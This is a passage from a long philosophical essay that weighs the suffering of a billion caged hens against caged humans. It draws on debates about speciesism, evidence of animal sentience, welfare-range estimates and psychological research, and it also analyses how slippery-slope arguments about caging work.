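Figdor's main argument against humanists who fall back on mental abilities draws on comparative psychology, the study of how minds differ between species. Researchers in this field increasingly treat the human mind as one product of evolution among many rather than the standard for the rest. Scrub jays, for example, seem to remember hiding their food in something like the way we remember past events. If human memory turns out to be better because it works for far more kinds of event, Figdor says, that would be a reason to admire it, as we admire a dog's nose, but not to give humans a higher moral status. Like Nussbaum, Figdor rejects the idea of a natural ranking of species. Anyone who picks memory rather than smell as the ability that confers status has already assumed that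 human lives are worth more.

Williams would agree with much of this, and neither he nor Diamond rests the case on human cleverness. Figdor's argument that no evolved capacity can justify valuing one kind of life above another may also rule out too much. The capacity to feel pain evolved too, and most people think it gives a hen a claim on us that a cabbage doesn't have.

Williams answers the comparison with racism differently from Setiya. He observes that racists made up claims about intelligence or character when they had to defend themselves, while people who say "it's a human being" don't usually feel the need to add anything. Savulescu objects that a racist could stop giving reasons too. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and never said the difference proved that humanism isn't a prejudice. That reading is fair, but it makes the observation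 a weak answer to the comparison, since a racist who gave no reasons would still be racist.

Williams also notes that other animals can't ask us to justify ourselves. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, but with hens that is the only question. The same is true of newborn babies, though, and nobody thinks their pain counts for less.

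Many of these arguments rest on a strong intuition that human suffering simply matters more. Kagan has suggested that people may rely on this intuition, just as Singer relies on intuition to draw the line at sentience. Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, asks why a racist couldn't say the same about the pain of white men. Hopster also finds the intuition suspiciously convenient for the people who have it. Some early research traces it to the discomfort of people who eat meat, though Hopster thinks it is unclear how much of the intuition this discomfort explains. A convenient belief can still be true, but it needs better support than being widely held.

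Samuel Director argues in *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* that neither side of the debate over speciesism can reasonably call the other prejudiced, because people who are equally well placed to judge disagree about it. This argument may well clear humanists such as Williams and Diamond of prejudice, but they could still be wrong.

### What humanism implies for the cages

Partiality gives us much more freedom in choosing whom to help than in choosing whom to harm. A mother may buy shoes for her own daughter before she helps a stranger's barefoot child, but she may not cage that child to make the shoes cheaper.

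If Williams is right, a rescuer may free the caged humans first without needing a theory of why hens matter less. But people who buy eggs from caged hens aren't choosing whom to rescue. They are helping to pay for the cages, and the benefit to other humans is cheaper eggs. McMahan thinks loyalty to our species does more harm than good overall. It may make people kinder to severely impaired humans, but it also encourages them to treat animals' interests as insignificant, and the animals who suffer as a result far outnumber the humans who benefit.

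Williams doesn't defend such treatment. He regards concern for animals as part of a humane outlook, and says opponents of speciesism quite often have a point about particular policies. But his view offers no way to work out how many hens a rescuer should leave in their cages to free one person.

Diamond would probably not want to work it out. She wrote as a vegetarian, and thinks we can see animals as "fellow creatures", whose company we enjoy and whom we can pity. People who see them this way often still eat them, but expect hunters to hunt fairly and farmers not to mistreat their animals. One of her friends raised his own pigs, gave them quite a good life and shot them himself. Treating an animal as nothing more than a stage in the production of meat doesn't fit this attitude. Most battery hens are treated as a stage in the production of eggs throughout their laying lives, so Diamond can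 condemn the cages without claiming that a hen's pain counts as much as a person's. She admits that her approach won't persuade someone who feels nothing for animals, but doubts that an abstract principle of equality would do any better.

On Setiya's view, the caged humans come first because they have rights against us that the hens lack, and they would have those rights even if every one of them had a severe cognitive disability. That priority doesn't justify leaving the hens in their cages. Figdor, who rejects humanism, accepts that humanists can be ardent supporters of animal welfare and could, for example, help to end the cruelty of industrial meat production without seriously affecting human lives. Humanists and their critics disagree about cases where saving animals would mean losing human lives, and freeing caged hens doesn't usually require that.

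Grau is a humanist who finds the case against factory farming "utterly convincing". He argues that being human can count for something, but says he doesn't try to settle how much. How much it counts matters greatly to a rescuer who can open either one human's cage or the cages of a thousand hens.

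## Is likeness to humans good evidence of what a creature feels?

A caged hen can't tell anyone how bad the cage is, so people have to judge from what they can observe, usually starting with how much she resembles them. Someone who thinks likeness to humans has no moral weight can still use it as evidence of what she feels.

### From our own pain to theirs

A woman who burns her hand on a stove feels pain, cradles the hand and keeps away from the stove afterwards. Her brother does the same when he burns himself, and he has nerves and a brain like hers, so she concludes that he feels pain too. This reasoning is called the argument from analogy. She can conclude the same about her dog, with a little less confidence because a dog is less like her, and she may have no confidence at all about a snail.

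The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that everyone starts to doubt whether animals are sentient at some point as the animals become less like humans. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) describes a few people who doubt that mammals other than primates are sentient, others who start to doubt at birds or fish, and many more who hesitate at animals without a backbone. Our confidence may not match which animals are sentient, because we lose it when an animal is unfamiliar, and an unfamiliar animal may feel a great deal.

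Doctors have mistaken unresponsiveness for unconsciousness even in a human. Kate Bainbridge was 26 when inflammation of her brain and spinal cord left her unresponsive for about five months, though she still slept and woke. The people treating her presumed that she was unconscious, and nobody told her about her feeding tube. When she could use a keyboard, she reported that she had been terrified, had wondered why she never ate, and had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain of having her airway suctioned. She was the same species as her doctors, with the same kind of brain, but she couldn't do any of the things that normally show that someone is in pain.

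Behaviour can also suggest feelings that aren't there. When we touch a hot stove, our hand starts to pull back before we feel anything, so an animal that jerks away from heat may be showing only a reflex. Simple learning doesn't prove much either, since a rat's spinal cord can learn a basic association after scientists disconnect it from the brain. Likeness to humans is useful evidence only if the shared trait is one that goes with feeling.

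### Birds, fish and octopuses

Birch asks whether an animal is a "sentience candidate", which doesn't require proof that it is sentient. An animal qualifies if the evidence suggests a serious chance of sentience that policymakers would be reckless to disregard, and if they know enough to work out what might harm the animal and how to prevent that harm.

The ancestors of birds and mammals separated between 170 and 340 million years ago, and hens, like other birds, have no neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain that some theories treat as essential for consciousness. They do have a region called the pallium, where the nerve cells form clusters instead of layers, and there is good evidence that it performs much the same functions. On several credible theories, this difference in layout doesn't affect whether a bird can be conscious.

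The case for fish is less secure, because scientists don't know how closely a fish's pallium functions like a neocortex. This case rests mainly on theories that locate sentience in the midbrain, an older region that all vertebrates share. Merker, one of the scientists behind these theories, thinks sentience comes from midbrain mechanisms that model the whole animal and its surroundings, and that these mechanisms go back to the first vertebrates. Panksepp, another of these scientists, remained agnostic about fish because nobody had shown that stimulating the relevant parts of a fish's brain produces the basic emotional responses seen in mammals.

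Experiments on behaviour add some support. In one, goldfish had to risk an electric shock to reach food, and their choices depended on how strong the shock was and how hungry they were. A reflex wouldn't vary with hunger. The fish seem to weigh the shock against the food, and pain helps humans make trade-offs like this.

Sharks might feel pain in a way that we would miss. Several studies have found that sharks have one of the two main types of nerve cell that detect injury, and a 2022 study found the other type in the head, though some writers have claimed that sharks have neither. Birch suggests that a shark might feel pain only around its head, where it can respond to an injury by letting go of its prey. Most sharks have to keep swimming to breathe, so they would gain little from pain in parts of the body they can't rest. Someone who watched a shark swim on with a wounded side could easily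 conclude that sharks feel nothing.

Octopuses are much more distant relatives. Their ancestors separated from ours at least 560 million years ago, and their brains are organised very differently. In 2021 Birch led a review for the British government of more than 300 studies of octopuses, crabs and related animals. The team settled on eight criteria before it weighed the evidence:

- The animal has receptors that detect harmful stimuli.
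- Parts of its brain combine information from different senses.
- Nerve pathways connect the receptors to those parts.
- Painkillers or similar substances change how it responds to harm.
- It trades off the risk of harm against a reward.
- It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending a wound.
- It learns about harm in ways that go beyond the simplest conditioning.
- When injured, it seeks out painkillers.

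The team reported with high confidence that octopuses meet at least seven of these. The government then extended its new animal welfare law to octopuses, crabs and their relatives.

These criteria are still based on analogy, because they come from what scientists know about pain in humans and other mammals. But they don't depend on whether an animal has a face, a voice or fur. Crayfish, for example, look nothing like us. When researchers at the University of Bordeaux stressed crayfish with electric fields, the animals avoided the brightly lit arms of a maze, and an anti-anxiety drug made for humans restored their willingness to explore. This is better evidence that crayfish feel anxious than anything about how they look, though it doesn't prove that they do.

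An animal that fails such a test may still be sentient. Entomologists have watched a locust keep eating while being eaten by a mantis, and they long took such behavior as a sign that insects feel no pain. Birch still counts adult insects as sentience candidates, since an animal might feel pleasure or fear without feeling pain from that kind of injury. He admits that his team's criteria focus on pain, mostly for practical reasons. *Dimensional welfare beyond pain*, a reply to his book, argues that legal protection has to cover other kinds of experience as well. The concept of welfare may not suit the species most distant from us, and Arndt and van der Staay (2024) ask in *Near and Dear?* what could replace it if so.

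If an animal's nervous system and behaviour work like ours, that is good evidence that it feels something, while a lack of likeness is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Intelligence, high or low, is a poor guide to what an animal feels. Scientists have more chances to detect feelings in a clever animal because it can take part in more experiments, but a less clever one may suffer just as much.

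### How many people do a billion hens equal?

We can know that a hen feels something without knowing how much. In a thought experiment, Eliosoff counts each hen as about 0.001 of a human, so a billion hens equal a million people. Eliosoff calls the ratio debatable and notes that counting brain cells would raise it to between 0.002 and 0.005, so a billion hens would equal 2 to 5 million people.

The number of neurons is a doubtful measure, though. Most of the neurons in a human brain are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement and seems to add nothing to conscious experience. Birch thinks the organisation of neurons matters much more than their number.

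Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, took a different approach. In 2023 it published estimates of the welfare ranges of 11 farmed species. A creature's welfare range is the distance between the best and worst it can feel, here given as a fraction of the human range. The median estimate for chickens was 0.332, with a 90% range from 0.002 to 0.869. If we use these figures as exchange rates, we get:

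| Basis for the ratio | One hen, as a fraction of a human | A billion hens equal |
|---|---|---|
| Eliosoff's thought experiment | 0.001 | 1 million people |
| Number of neurons | 0.002 to 0.005 | 2 to 5 million people |
| Welfare range, low estimate | 0.002 | 2 million people |
| Welfare range, median | 0.332 | 332 million people |
| Welfare range, high estimate | 0.869 | 869 million people |

The project's results later became a book from Oxford University Press, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, which calls them tentative. Its average for chickens is about 0.40, which equates a billion hens with 400 million people. Fischer, who edited the book, writes in *New Open Access Book* that the basic method has not changed, and still stands by the project's main claim that many farmed animals can probably feel pains not much less intense than the worst of ours.

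Even the low estimate is twice Eliosoff's ratio. But the low and high estimates are very far apart, and the middle estimate depends heavily on how the researchers calculated it.

### How the researchers reached 0.33

Nobody can measure how intensely a hen feels something, so the researchers looked for indirect signs. They worked in four steps:

1. They started with theories of what pleasure and pain are for. Feelings might tell an animal that something is good or bad, help it to compare its options, or help it to learn.
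2. They listed about a hundred traits that might vary with these functions. One was reversal learning, the ability to drop a habit that used to bring a reward and switch to another.
3. They searched the scientific literature to see which species have each trait.
4. They combined the answers in several models and ran computer simulations to get a range of possible results.

The researchers then adjusted their estimates to give some weight to how fast a light can flicker before an animal sees it as steady, because some animals may fit more experience into a second than we do. They also reduced each estimate to allow for the chance that the species isn't sentient. For hens, this takes off only about an eighth, because *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, the project's technical document, puts the average probability that chickens are sentient at 0.876.

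The result depends largely on how many human-like traits scientists have found in chickens. This method is a numerical version of the argument from analogy and has the same weakness, because an animal that felt intense pain but had few of the listed traits would get a low score.

The evidence about these traits is also limited. According to Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table*, researchers don't know whether many species have many of the traits, and some of the largest gaps concern emotion. Scientists rarely show that an animal lacks a trait, which might make the estimates too high. Rethink Priorities accepts that this could justify cutting the estimates by 25% to 50%, but not by 90%. It points out that it already treats missing evidence as counting against an animal, and that animals have often turned out to be more capable than people expected.

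Each trait counts as either present or absent, although many come in degrees. Hens and humans, for example, both care for their young, but very differently. The researchers couldn't find a way to score the difference without favouring humans from the start. The method also gives bees a slightly higher median than salmon. The researchers find this implausible, but they kept the result because they had no principled way to correct it.

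The most serious objection is that none of the traits measures how intense a feeling is. Humans can feel homesick, humiliated or proud of a grandchild, and probably have a much greater variety of feelings than hens. But a list of abilities can't easily show whether the worst human pain is also more intense than the worst hen pain. If hens are sentient and only pleasure and pain matter, Rethink Priorities gives just a 65% probability that their welfare range is within a factor of ten of ours. It calls its numbers placeholders and has no independent way to check them.

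### What the welfare range leaves out

A welfare range of 0.33 for chickens compares the extremes of what a chicken and a person can feel at a given moment. It doesn't account for how long each lives, so it doesn't mean that one person is worth three chickens, and we can't use it to decide whether to save a person's life or three hens'. Lifespan matters less when we consider cages, because farmers replace the hens every year or so and a billion are caged at any time. We can therefore compare a year of their suffering with a year of suffering in a caged human population.

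The welfare range also doesn't measure how bad a cage is. The figure of 332 million people is based on the assumption that a cage takes a hen as far towards her worst possible state as an equivalent cage would take a person. But a person would know that the cage was for life and might think about it every day. Suppose that a cage takes a person 80% of the way from neutral to the worst possible state, and a hen only 20%. The hen's suffering would then be a quarter of what the welfare range alone implies, and a billion caged hens would suffer as much as 83 million caged people. A cage could also take a hen further than a person, since a person can sometimes find comfort in prayer or in talking to the people in the next cage.

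Rethink Priorities shows how to combine the two kinds of information in an example with made-up numbers. Suppose human welfare runs from −50 to 50 and a hen's runs a tenth as far, from −5 to 5. Suppose also that hens in battery cages are halfway to their worst state, at −2.5, and cage-free hens are a quarter of the way there, at −1.25. Moving a hen out of the cage then gains 1.25 points a year, or 2.5% of the 50 points between a neutral human life and one in full health. Moving forty hens out for a year would do as much good as giving one person a year of healthy life. If a hen's welfare range were 0.332 of a human's instead of 0.1, it would take about twelve hens.

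The example assumes that a creature's best and worst states are equally far from neutral. If a hen's welfare instead ran from −9 to 1, her welfare range would be the same size, but the cage could do her much more harm.

Two moral assumptions also matter. The first is hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. People who reject it think other things matter too, such as friendship and achievement, and may give more weight to human lives. Rethink Priorities thinks rejecting hedonism could reduce its estimates for animals by about two-thirds, but not much more. The second assumption, which Kagan denies, is that equal amounts of welfare count equally no matter who has them.

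We can apply both discounts together. Cutting 0.332 by two-thirds gives about 0.11. If a hen also has 0.05 times the moral status of a human, as in the made-up example of Kagan's view, she counts for about 0.0055 of a human, so a billion hens count as much as about 5.5 million people. With the low estimate of 0.002 in place of 0.332, they count as much as about 33,000 people.

Most people would still consider 33,000 people in cages an emergency, even though that is far fewer than 332 million. A billion hens would be equivalent to fewer than a thousand people only if each hen counted for less than a millionth of a human. Nobody can prove that a weight that low is wrong, but choosing it takes far more confidence than the evidence supports.

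### How well do we judge other animals?

Many people would reject these numbers because they don't feel right. Psychological research on where such feelings come from gives us some reason to distrust them.

Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, showed about 3,500 people pairs of photographs of different organisms in an online survey. They measured empathy by asking some people which organism they felt better able to understand emotionally, and compassion by asking others which they would save first. The longer ago a species' ancestors separated from ours, the less empathy people reported. The correlation was strong, though empathy levelled off at a minimum beyond a certain evolutionary distance. Compassion followed much the same pattern.

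People reasoning well from analogy would give answers like these, because closer relatives are on average more like us in ways that go with feeling. But so would people who were just responding to eyes and limbs, and the researchers favour that explanation. The survey results fit both. They do suggest that we should be wary of our reactions to distant species, because someone who feels almost nothing for any animal beyond a certain distance from us can't use that feeling to tell which of them suffer.

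Children don't rank humans as far above animals as adults do. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked 622 adults and children aged five to nine to choose between saving humans and saving dogs or pigs in a series of dilemmas. Almost all the adults would save one human over even a hundred animals. Children often chose several dogs over one human, and many valued one dog's life as much as one human's. They valued pigs less than dogs, but most still chose to save ten pigs over one person.

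The researchers conclude that people probably learn from their society to put humans so far ahead of other animals. This view could still be correct, since children also learn from their society that the earth goes round the sun. The dilemmas were also about whose life to save, and someone can think a human life is worth more without thinking that a pig feels less pain. The gap between dogs and pigs is harder to defend, because children are unlikely to have good evidence that dogs feel more than pigs. The gap may instead come from the fact that many children live with dogs and eat pigs.

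### Do we think less of the animals we eat?

Most people care about animals and also eat them, which psychologists call the meat paradox. One way to relieve the discomfort this causes is to believe that the animals we eat don't have much of a mind. *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian and colleagues, 2012) tested this idea, but with small groups of Australian students. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated two of the studies with 959 American meat-eaters. The researchers published their plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

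In the first study, each person rated eight animals from a list of 32. They said how far each animal had mental capacities such as pain, fear and memory, whether they would eat it, and how wrong it would be to do so. People were more willing to eat animals they credited with less of a mind (r = −0.45, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 no relationship). The correlation in the original study was −0.42. People also thought it more wrong to eat animals they credited with more of a mind (r = 0.83).

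This doesn't show that eating animals changes what people believe about them. People may instead avoid eating gorillas because they think gorillas have rich minds. The pattern also almost disappeared when the researchers compared people instead of animals. People who thought animals in general had more of a mind were barely less willing to eat them (r = −0.06).

The second study was an experiment, so it is better evidence about cause and effect. Everyone saw pictures of a cow and a lamb. They read that one would move to another paddock to graze with others of its kind, and that the other would go to a slaughterhouse and end up as meat in supermarkets. They then rated each animal's mental capacities on a scale from 1 to 7. The animal bound for slaughter scored 4.66 on average, and the animal bound for the paddock scored 4.81.

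That is a difference of 0.15 points. The standardised effect size, which divides the average difference by how much it varied between people, was d = 0.30, compared with 0.40 in the original study. With so many participants, the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. It also doesn't prove a motive, because the description of the grazing animal mentions companions and a life to come. Those details might have made readers think more about its mind even if they had no wish to excuse eating the other animal. The researchers suggest running the study on vegetarians, who shouldn't show the effect if guilt about eating meat is the cause.

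If motivated denial works as Jacobs and colleagues think, a few sentences about slaughter were enough to produce it. A lifetime of eating chicken might do much more, although the experiment doesn't show that. The effect it found is far too small to explain why one person counts a hen as a third of a human and another as a thousandth.

### Power and convenient beliefs

Eliosoff argues that people underestimate animals as part of a broader pattern. When one group has much more power than another, it tends to exploit the weaker group and then find reasons why this is acceptable. The post gives slavery, colonialism and patriarchy as examples, and Eliosoff thinks the real explanation in each case was often just that the stronger group could get away with it.

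In the case of farm animals, Eliosoff blames two biases. One is status quo bias, the tendency to accept whatever we are used to. Factory farming seems normal because it has existed for most people's entire lives. The other is self-interest. People like cheap meat and eggs, which gives them a motive to believe that hens don't suffer much or don't care about freedom. Eliosoff imagines a time traveller from an advanced civilisation just staring in response to an attempt to explain gestation crates, the narrow stalls that confine pregnant sows.

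Eliosoff admits that the traveller might not be shocked, because a wiser civilisation might have found that factory farming was justified. The argument also can't show that hens suffer. A convenient belief can be true, as is almost certainly the case with most people's belief that rocks feel nothing. If we dismissed every belief that suited us, we would have no answer to someone who campaigned for the rights of rocks.

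Eliosoff therefore asks only that we check convenient arguments with extra care. The belief that gravel feels nothing is quick to check, because gravel has no nervous system and does nothing that feeling would explain. The belief that hens barely suffer is poorly supported, because their brains and behaviour give us good reason to think they feel pain, and no good reason to think they feel only a tiny fraction of what we do.

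Eliosoff also uses the argument against longtermists, who might find it convenient to think that the future matters more than the hens. One commenter objected that this view isn't convenient, because many longtermists hate turning away from terrible suffering and would feel more comfortable giving money to help animals or poor people. This is a fair reply about motives, and it shows how easily the argument can be used against people who don't have that bias.

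A better test is to imagine that factory farming didn't exist and someone proposed to start it. Eliosoff thinks the usual defences would sound much less convincing. Octopus farming is close to a real example. Birch thinks octopus farms are very unlikely to meet reasonable standards of welfare and humane slaughter, and that a ban would be justified. The comparison is imperfect, because octopuses may be especially hard to farm well. But Rethink Priorities gives octopuses a lower median welfare range than chickens, 0.213 against 0.332. So someone who would ban octopus farms but accept battery cages can't easily explain the difference by how much each animal is likely to feel.

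## How can accepting one harm make another more likely?

Caging a hen does extra harm if it makes later cagings more likely, however much or little she feels. The same is true of caging a human, though Eliosoff doesn't explain how one caging would lead to another. Objecting to an act because it makes a later, worse act more likely is a slippery slope argument.

### What the argument has to show

The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) that one step can lead to a worse one because different people may be deciding. A voter can be certain that she would never support the later step and still worry that her vote for the first will lead other voters to support it. Even if she can distinguish the two steps, other voters may not draw the line where she does. This is Volokh's reply to critics of slippery slope arguments, which logic textbooks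 often list as fallacies. The critics ask why we shouldn't take the first step if it is harmless and refuse the later one if it is terrible.

Frederick Schauer, another legal scholar, called the first step the "instant case" and the later one the "danger case" in the 1985 article *Slippery Slopes*. As Mayo explains in *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates*, Schauer used the term "slippery slope" only when the instant case is unobjectionable in itself. Caging people is obviously wrong in itself, so Eliosoff's suggestion doesn't fit Schauer's definition. This matters little here, because we can estimate the later harm the same way whether or not the first act was wrong.

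If A is the first act and B is the later harm, then:

expected extra harm = (chance of B with A − chance of B without A) × size of B

The part in brackets is the p that we multiplied by L earlier. Suppose a later government has a 2% chance of caging 10 million people, and caging a different group now raises that chance to 3%. The increase of one percentage point adds 100,000 expected victims. Multiplying by the full 3% would give 300,000, which wrongly includes the 200,000 we would expect without the first caging.

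Many slippery slope arguments involve several steps, and their probabilities multiply. Suppose there is a 30% chance that caging suspected terrorists leads to caging their relatives, and then a 10% chance that caging the relatives leads to caging everyone of the same religion. The chance of reaching the last step by this route is only 3%. Each extra step makes the whole story less likely, even though the added detail may make it sound more convincing.

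Schauer thought people overused slippery slope arguments, and called many of them "widely exaggerated" in a passage quoted by The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog. Enoch argues in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* that these arguments assume people are bad at sticking to distinctions. If so, people will also be bad at sticking to the one between good and bad slippery slope arguments, so perhaps nobody should use them at all. That conclusion seems too strong, since we can often tell the good ones from the bad by asking how the first step would lead to the second and how likely that is.

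People seem to consider probability when they judge slippery slope arguments. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, asked 60 psychology students to rate how convincing they found several such arguments, including one that legalising voluntary euthanasia would lead to "medical murder". The researchers varied how likely the later harm seemed and how bad it was, and students found the arguments more convincing when the harm was more likely or worse. But the researchers defined likelihood as the chance of the later harm given the first step. To tell whether the first step makes the harm more likely, we also need to know how likely the harm is without it.

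### Precedent

A court that allows something usually has to give a reason, and that reason may apply to many other cases. On his blog at the magazine *Reason*, Volokh imagines a court upholding a ban on racist advocacy because racist ideas are wrong. Other judges could then use the same reasoning to uphold bans on antiwar or socialist ideas.

Suppose a court lets the government lock up people with a deadly infection. If the court's reason is that nothing else would stop them from infecting others, the ruling applies to few other people. If the reason is that the government may lock up anyone it considers dangerous, the ruling could also apply to the government's opponents.

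Even a careful court can't control which of its reasons people remember. In *Smith v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that the police didn't need a warrant to obtain a list of the phone numbers someone had dialled. One of its three main reasons was that callers know the phone company records the numbers. Volokh points out that this reason didn't apply to the internet. But when people argued about internet tracking more than twenty years later, they had largely forgotten this reason, and many accepted the comparison between internet tracking and recording phone numbers.

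A ruling in favour of hen cages would be a precedent for caging people only if the court's reason also applied to people. The reason wouldn't apply if it was that hens are property, but it might if it was that hens cannot bear legal duties, because babies can't bear them either. Even then, any court would surely avoid concluding that babies may be caged.

### Changed attitudes

When people aren't sure what is right, they may take the law as a guide. Volokh expects this to happen most when they have no strong feelings about an issue, find it complicated and trust the people who make the rules. He admits this is unproven.

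A shopper who has never thought about hen cages may assume that a legal cage can't be very cruel, and may then accept similar cages for quail. Hardly anyone would reason this way about a law that put their neighbours in cages, but people might do so about the detention of foreigners whom the government describes as a security risk, because they don't know the foreigners and assume that the government has better information.

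People who would object to a large change may also accept it in small steps. Few voters have time to fight every minor change, and Volokh thinks journalists lose interest by the sixth or seventh step. A government that wants to hold suspects for a year without trial could start with a week and extend the limit one week at a time.

A second experiment by Corner and colleagues tested one way this might work. They told students about a fictional dispute over which parts of Finland deserved protection as areas of outstanding natural beauty. To qualify, an area needed an unusually high number of large animal species, but the students didn't know the exact number required. Areas with 114 and 149 species had failed to qualify, while areas with 224 and 259 had succeeded.

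The researchers then told one group that an area with 194 species had also qualified, and told another group that an area with 218 species had. Both groups were asked whether an area with 179 species qualified. In the first group, 11 of 15 students said it did, compared with none of the 15 in the second. Accepting the area with 194 species had apparently lowered the threshold enough for most of the first group to accept the one with 179.

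Two other groups of students read a slippery slope argument that used the same numbers. It warned that protecting the first area would lead to protecting the area with 179 species. Students found the argument more convincing when the first area had 194 species (an average rating of 4, against 2.6). This was also the case in which other students had gone from protecting the first area to protecting the second.

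In *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (2011), the same researchers reported three more experiments, which showed that people are more likely to put the two ends of a slope in the same category when those ends are more alike. Another group of people is much more similar to a caged group of people than hens are, and quail are much more similar to caged hens than people are. Likeness may therefore affect whether caging one kind leads to caging another, but the relevant likeness is between the present victims and the next ones, whether or not either group resembles us.

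The evidence for this is thin. Anderson and colleagues (2025) observe in *And the next thing you know* that only a few lines of research have examined the psychology of slippery slopes. The students also had no reason to care about Finnish land, while someone deciding whether to cage people would have strong feelings about it. The experiments make it plausible that categories can stretch, but they don't show how far people's moral objections would change as a result.

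### Lower costs

A first step can lead to a second even if nobody changes their mind. Volokh imagines a vote on street cameras in which 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. But 30% of each of the last two groups think cameras are too expensive.

Cameras with face recognition would get only 42% of the vote. Cameras alone would get 56%, because people who want face recognition would rather have plain cameras than none. Once the city had paid for the cameras, their cost would no longer put anyone off, and 60% would vote to add face recognition. The people who wanted only plain cameras would have helped to bring about something they oppose.

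Prison camps could work the same way. Suppose a camp costs $500 million to build and $20 million a year to run, and a government would pay up to $100 million to lock up a group of protesters for a year. It wouldn't build a camp for them, but if it already had an empty one left over from an epidemic, it could lock them up for $20 million. It might also have kept the trained guards, legal powers and experienced officials.

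Information collected for one policy can also make a later one easier to carry out. Volokh's main example is gun registration, which would let the government know whose homes to search if it later banned guns. A register of a religious minority's members would make it easier to round them up, even if the government had created it for a harmless purpose such as funding their schools.

Laws also create a need for enforcement. Volokh describes voters who would prefer marijuana to be legal but support harsh penalties once it is banned, because they dislike seeing people ignore the law. Suppose a government orders a minority to stay in one district and many of them keep leaving. Some voters who opposed the order might then support building a fence to enforce it.

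Past investment also helps to keep hens in cages, and the same equipment may be useful for another kind of bird. But battery cages can't hold people, and poultry workers don't learn how to run a prison. We therefore have reason to expect investment in caging people or hens to lead to more caging of the same kind, but little reason to expect it to lead to caging the other.

### Interests that defend the practice

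Once a practice exists, some people depend on it. Volokh imagines a government that legalises marijuana but bans advertisements for it. The new industry would have money, employees and friendly politicians, and could use them to get the ban repealed. A new government agency can create similar pressure, because its staff and the people it serves want it to grow.

People don't have to hate prisoners or hens to have reasons to keep them confined. Guards, builders and towns near a prison camp would have reasons to keep it full. Egg producers, cage manufacturers and shoppers who want cheap eggs have reasons to defend hen cages.

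Caging people can also remove votes against further caging, which caging hens can't do because hens don't vote. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of voters and always votes against new camps, while everyone else supports them by 54% to 46%. If everyone votes, the camps get 48.6% and lose. If an earlier emergency order has locked up the minority and stopped them from voting, the camps get 54% and win, although nobody has changed their mind.

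### What stops a slope

People who accept one harm may have no reason to commit another. The US government's power to tax would in theory let it take everyone's whole income, but The Incidental Economist points out that this isn't a real danger, because no government has an incentive to wreck its own economy. Farmers cage hens because it makes eggs cheaper. This gives nobody a reason to cage people, so a government would need some other motive to do it, such as fear or a wish to take their land.

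Voters in the middle can also keep the policy they prefer. If 30% of people want no cameras, 40% want plain ones and 30% want cameras with face recognition, the middle group can vote with the face recognition supporters to install cameras, then with the camera opponents to keep out face recognition. This works as long as the people who wanted no cameras still prefer plain ones to face recognition after the city has installed cameras.

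Clear rules also help. A judge can easily tell whether the police have held someone for more than 48 hours without a hearing, but a rule against holding people for an "unreasonable" time is easier to stretch, because each case can be slightly longer than the last. A constitutional right can make people more willing to accept a small restriction, because they have less reason to fear a larger one later.

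Even a clear line works only if people defend it. Volokh cites Bernard Williams, a philosopher who defended loyalty to our species, to show that a distinction can be entirely reasonable and still fail in practice. For example, a constitutional right to a hearing won't protect prisoners if the guards ignore the courts.

Finally, the first step can provoke a backlash. Volokh suggests that gun registration might energise gun owners and make them better at fighting further restrictions. Battery cages similarly helped to create the campaign against them. If outrage at one caging cut the chance of caging another 10 million people from 2% to 1.5%, it would reduce the expected number of later victims by 50,000, though the first victims would still be caged. Refusing to act can also provoke a backlash, for example if a government rejects a short quarantine and frightened voters then demand something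 much harsher.

These effects can oppose each other. A successful first step may anger opponents, but it may also make its supporters look powerful and persuade politicians to back their next proposal. The probability in the formula is the net result of all these effects, so a plausible mechanism isn't enough to show that the first step makes the second more likely.

### Why repetition doesn't prove a slope

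Even if a second harm usually follows a first, the first may not have made it more likely. Volokh notes that governments in England, New York City and Australia confiscated some guns after requiring owners to register them. But a place where many voters dislike guns is more likely to adopt both policies, even if registration makes no difference. He thinks registration probably did make confiscation easier, but admits that nobody can be sure it was a cause. He wanted to include case studies of slippery slopes, but decided that they might be "more controversial than persuasive".

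The same problem arises with atrocities. Imagine 100 states, of which 20 are high-risk, perhaps because they have weak courts and bitter ethnic conflict. Each high-risk state has a 30% chance of committing an atrocity in any given period. Each of the other 80 has a 2% chance. An atrocity in one period has no effect at all on the next. On average, we would see:

| | High-risk states | Low-risk states | All states |
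|---|---|---|---|
| Atrocity in the first period | 6 | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| Of these, atrocity in the second period | 1.8 | 0.03 | 1.83 |
| No atrocity in the first period | 14 | 78.4 | 92.4 |
| Of these, atrocity in the second period | 4.2 | 1.57 | 5.77 |

Among states with an atrocity in the first period, about 24% have one in the second (1.83 out of 7.6), compared with about 6% of the rest (5.77 out of 92.4). The rate is about four times as high in the first group because a state that has had one atrocity is probably one of the high-risk ones. The first atrocity does not itself make another more likely.

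If each later atrocity had 10 million victims, someone who mistook the gap of 18 percentage points for the effect of the first atrocity would calculate that the first one added 1.8 million expected victims, when it added none.

If we knew which states were high-risk, we could compare them only with one another, and the gap would disappear. In practice we can measure risk factors such as poverty and weak courts, but we may miss an important one. When one episode of confinement follows another, historians can also look for signs that the first made the second more likely, such as a government reusing the same camps or citing the same law. Similarly, when people hurt animals and later hurt people, a violent childhood might explain both.

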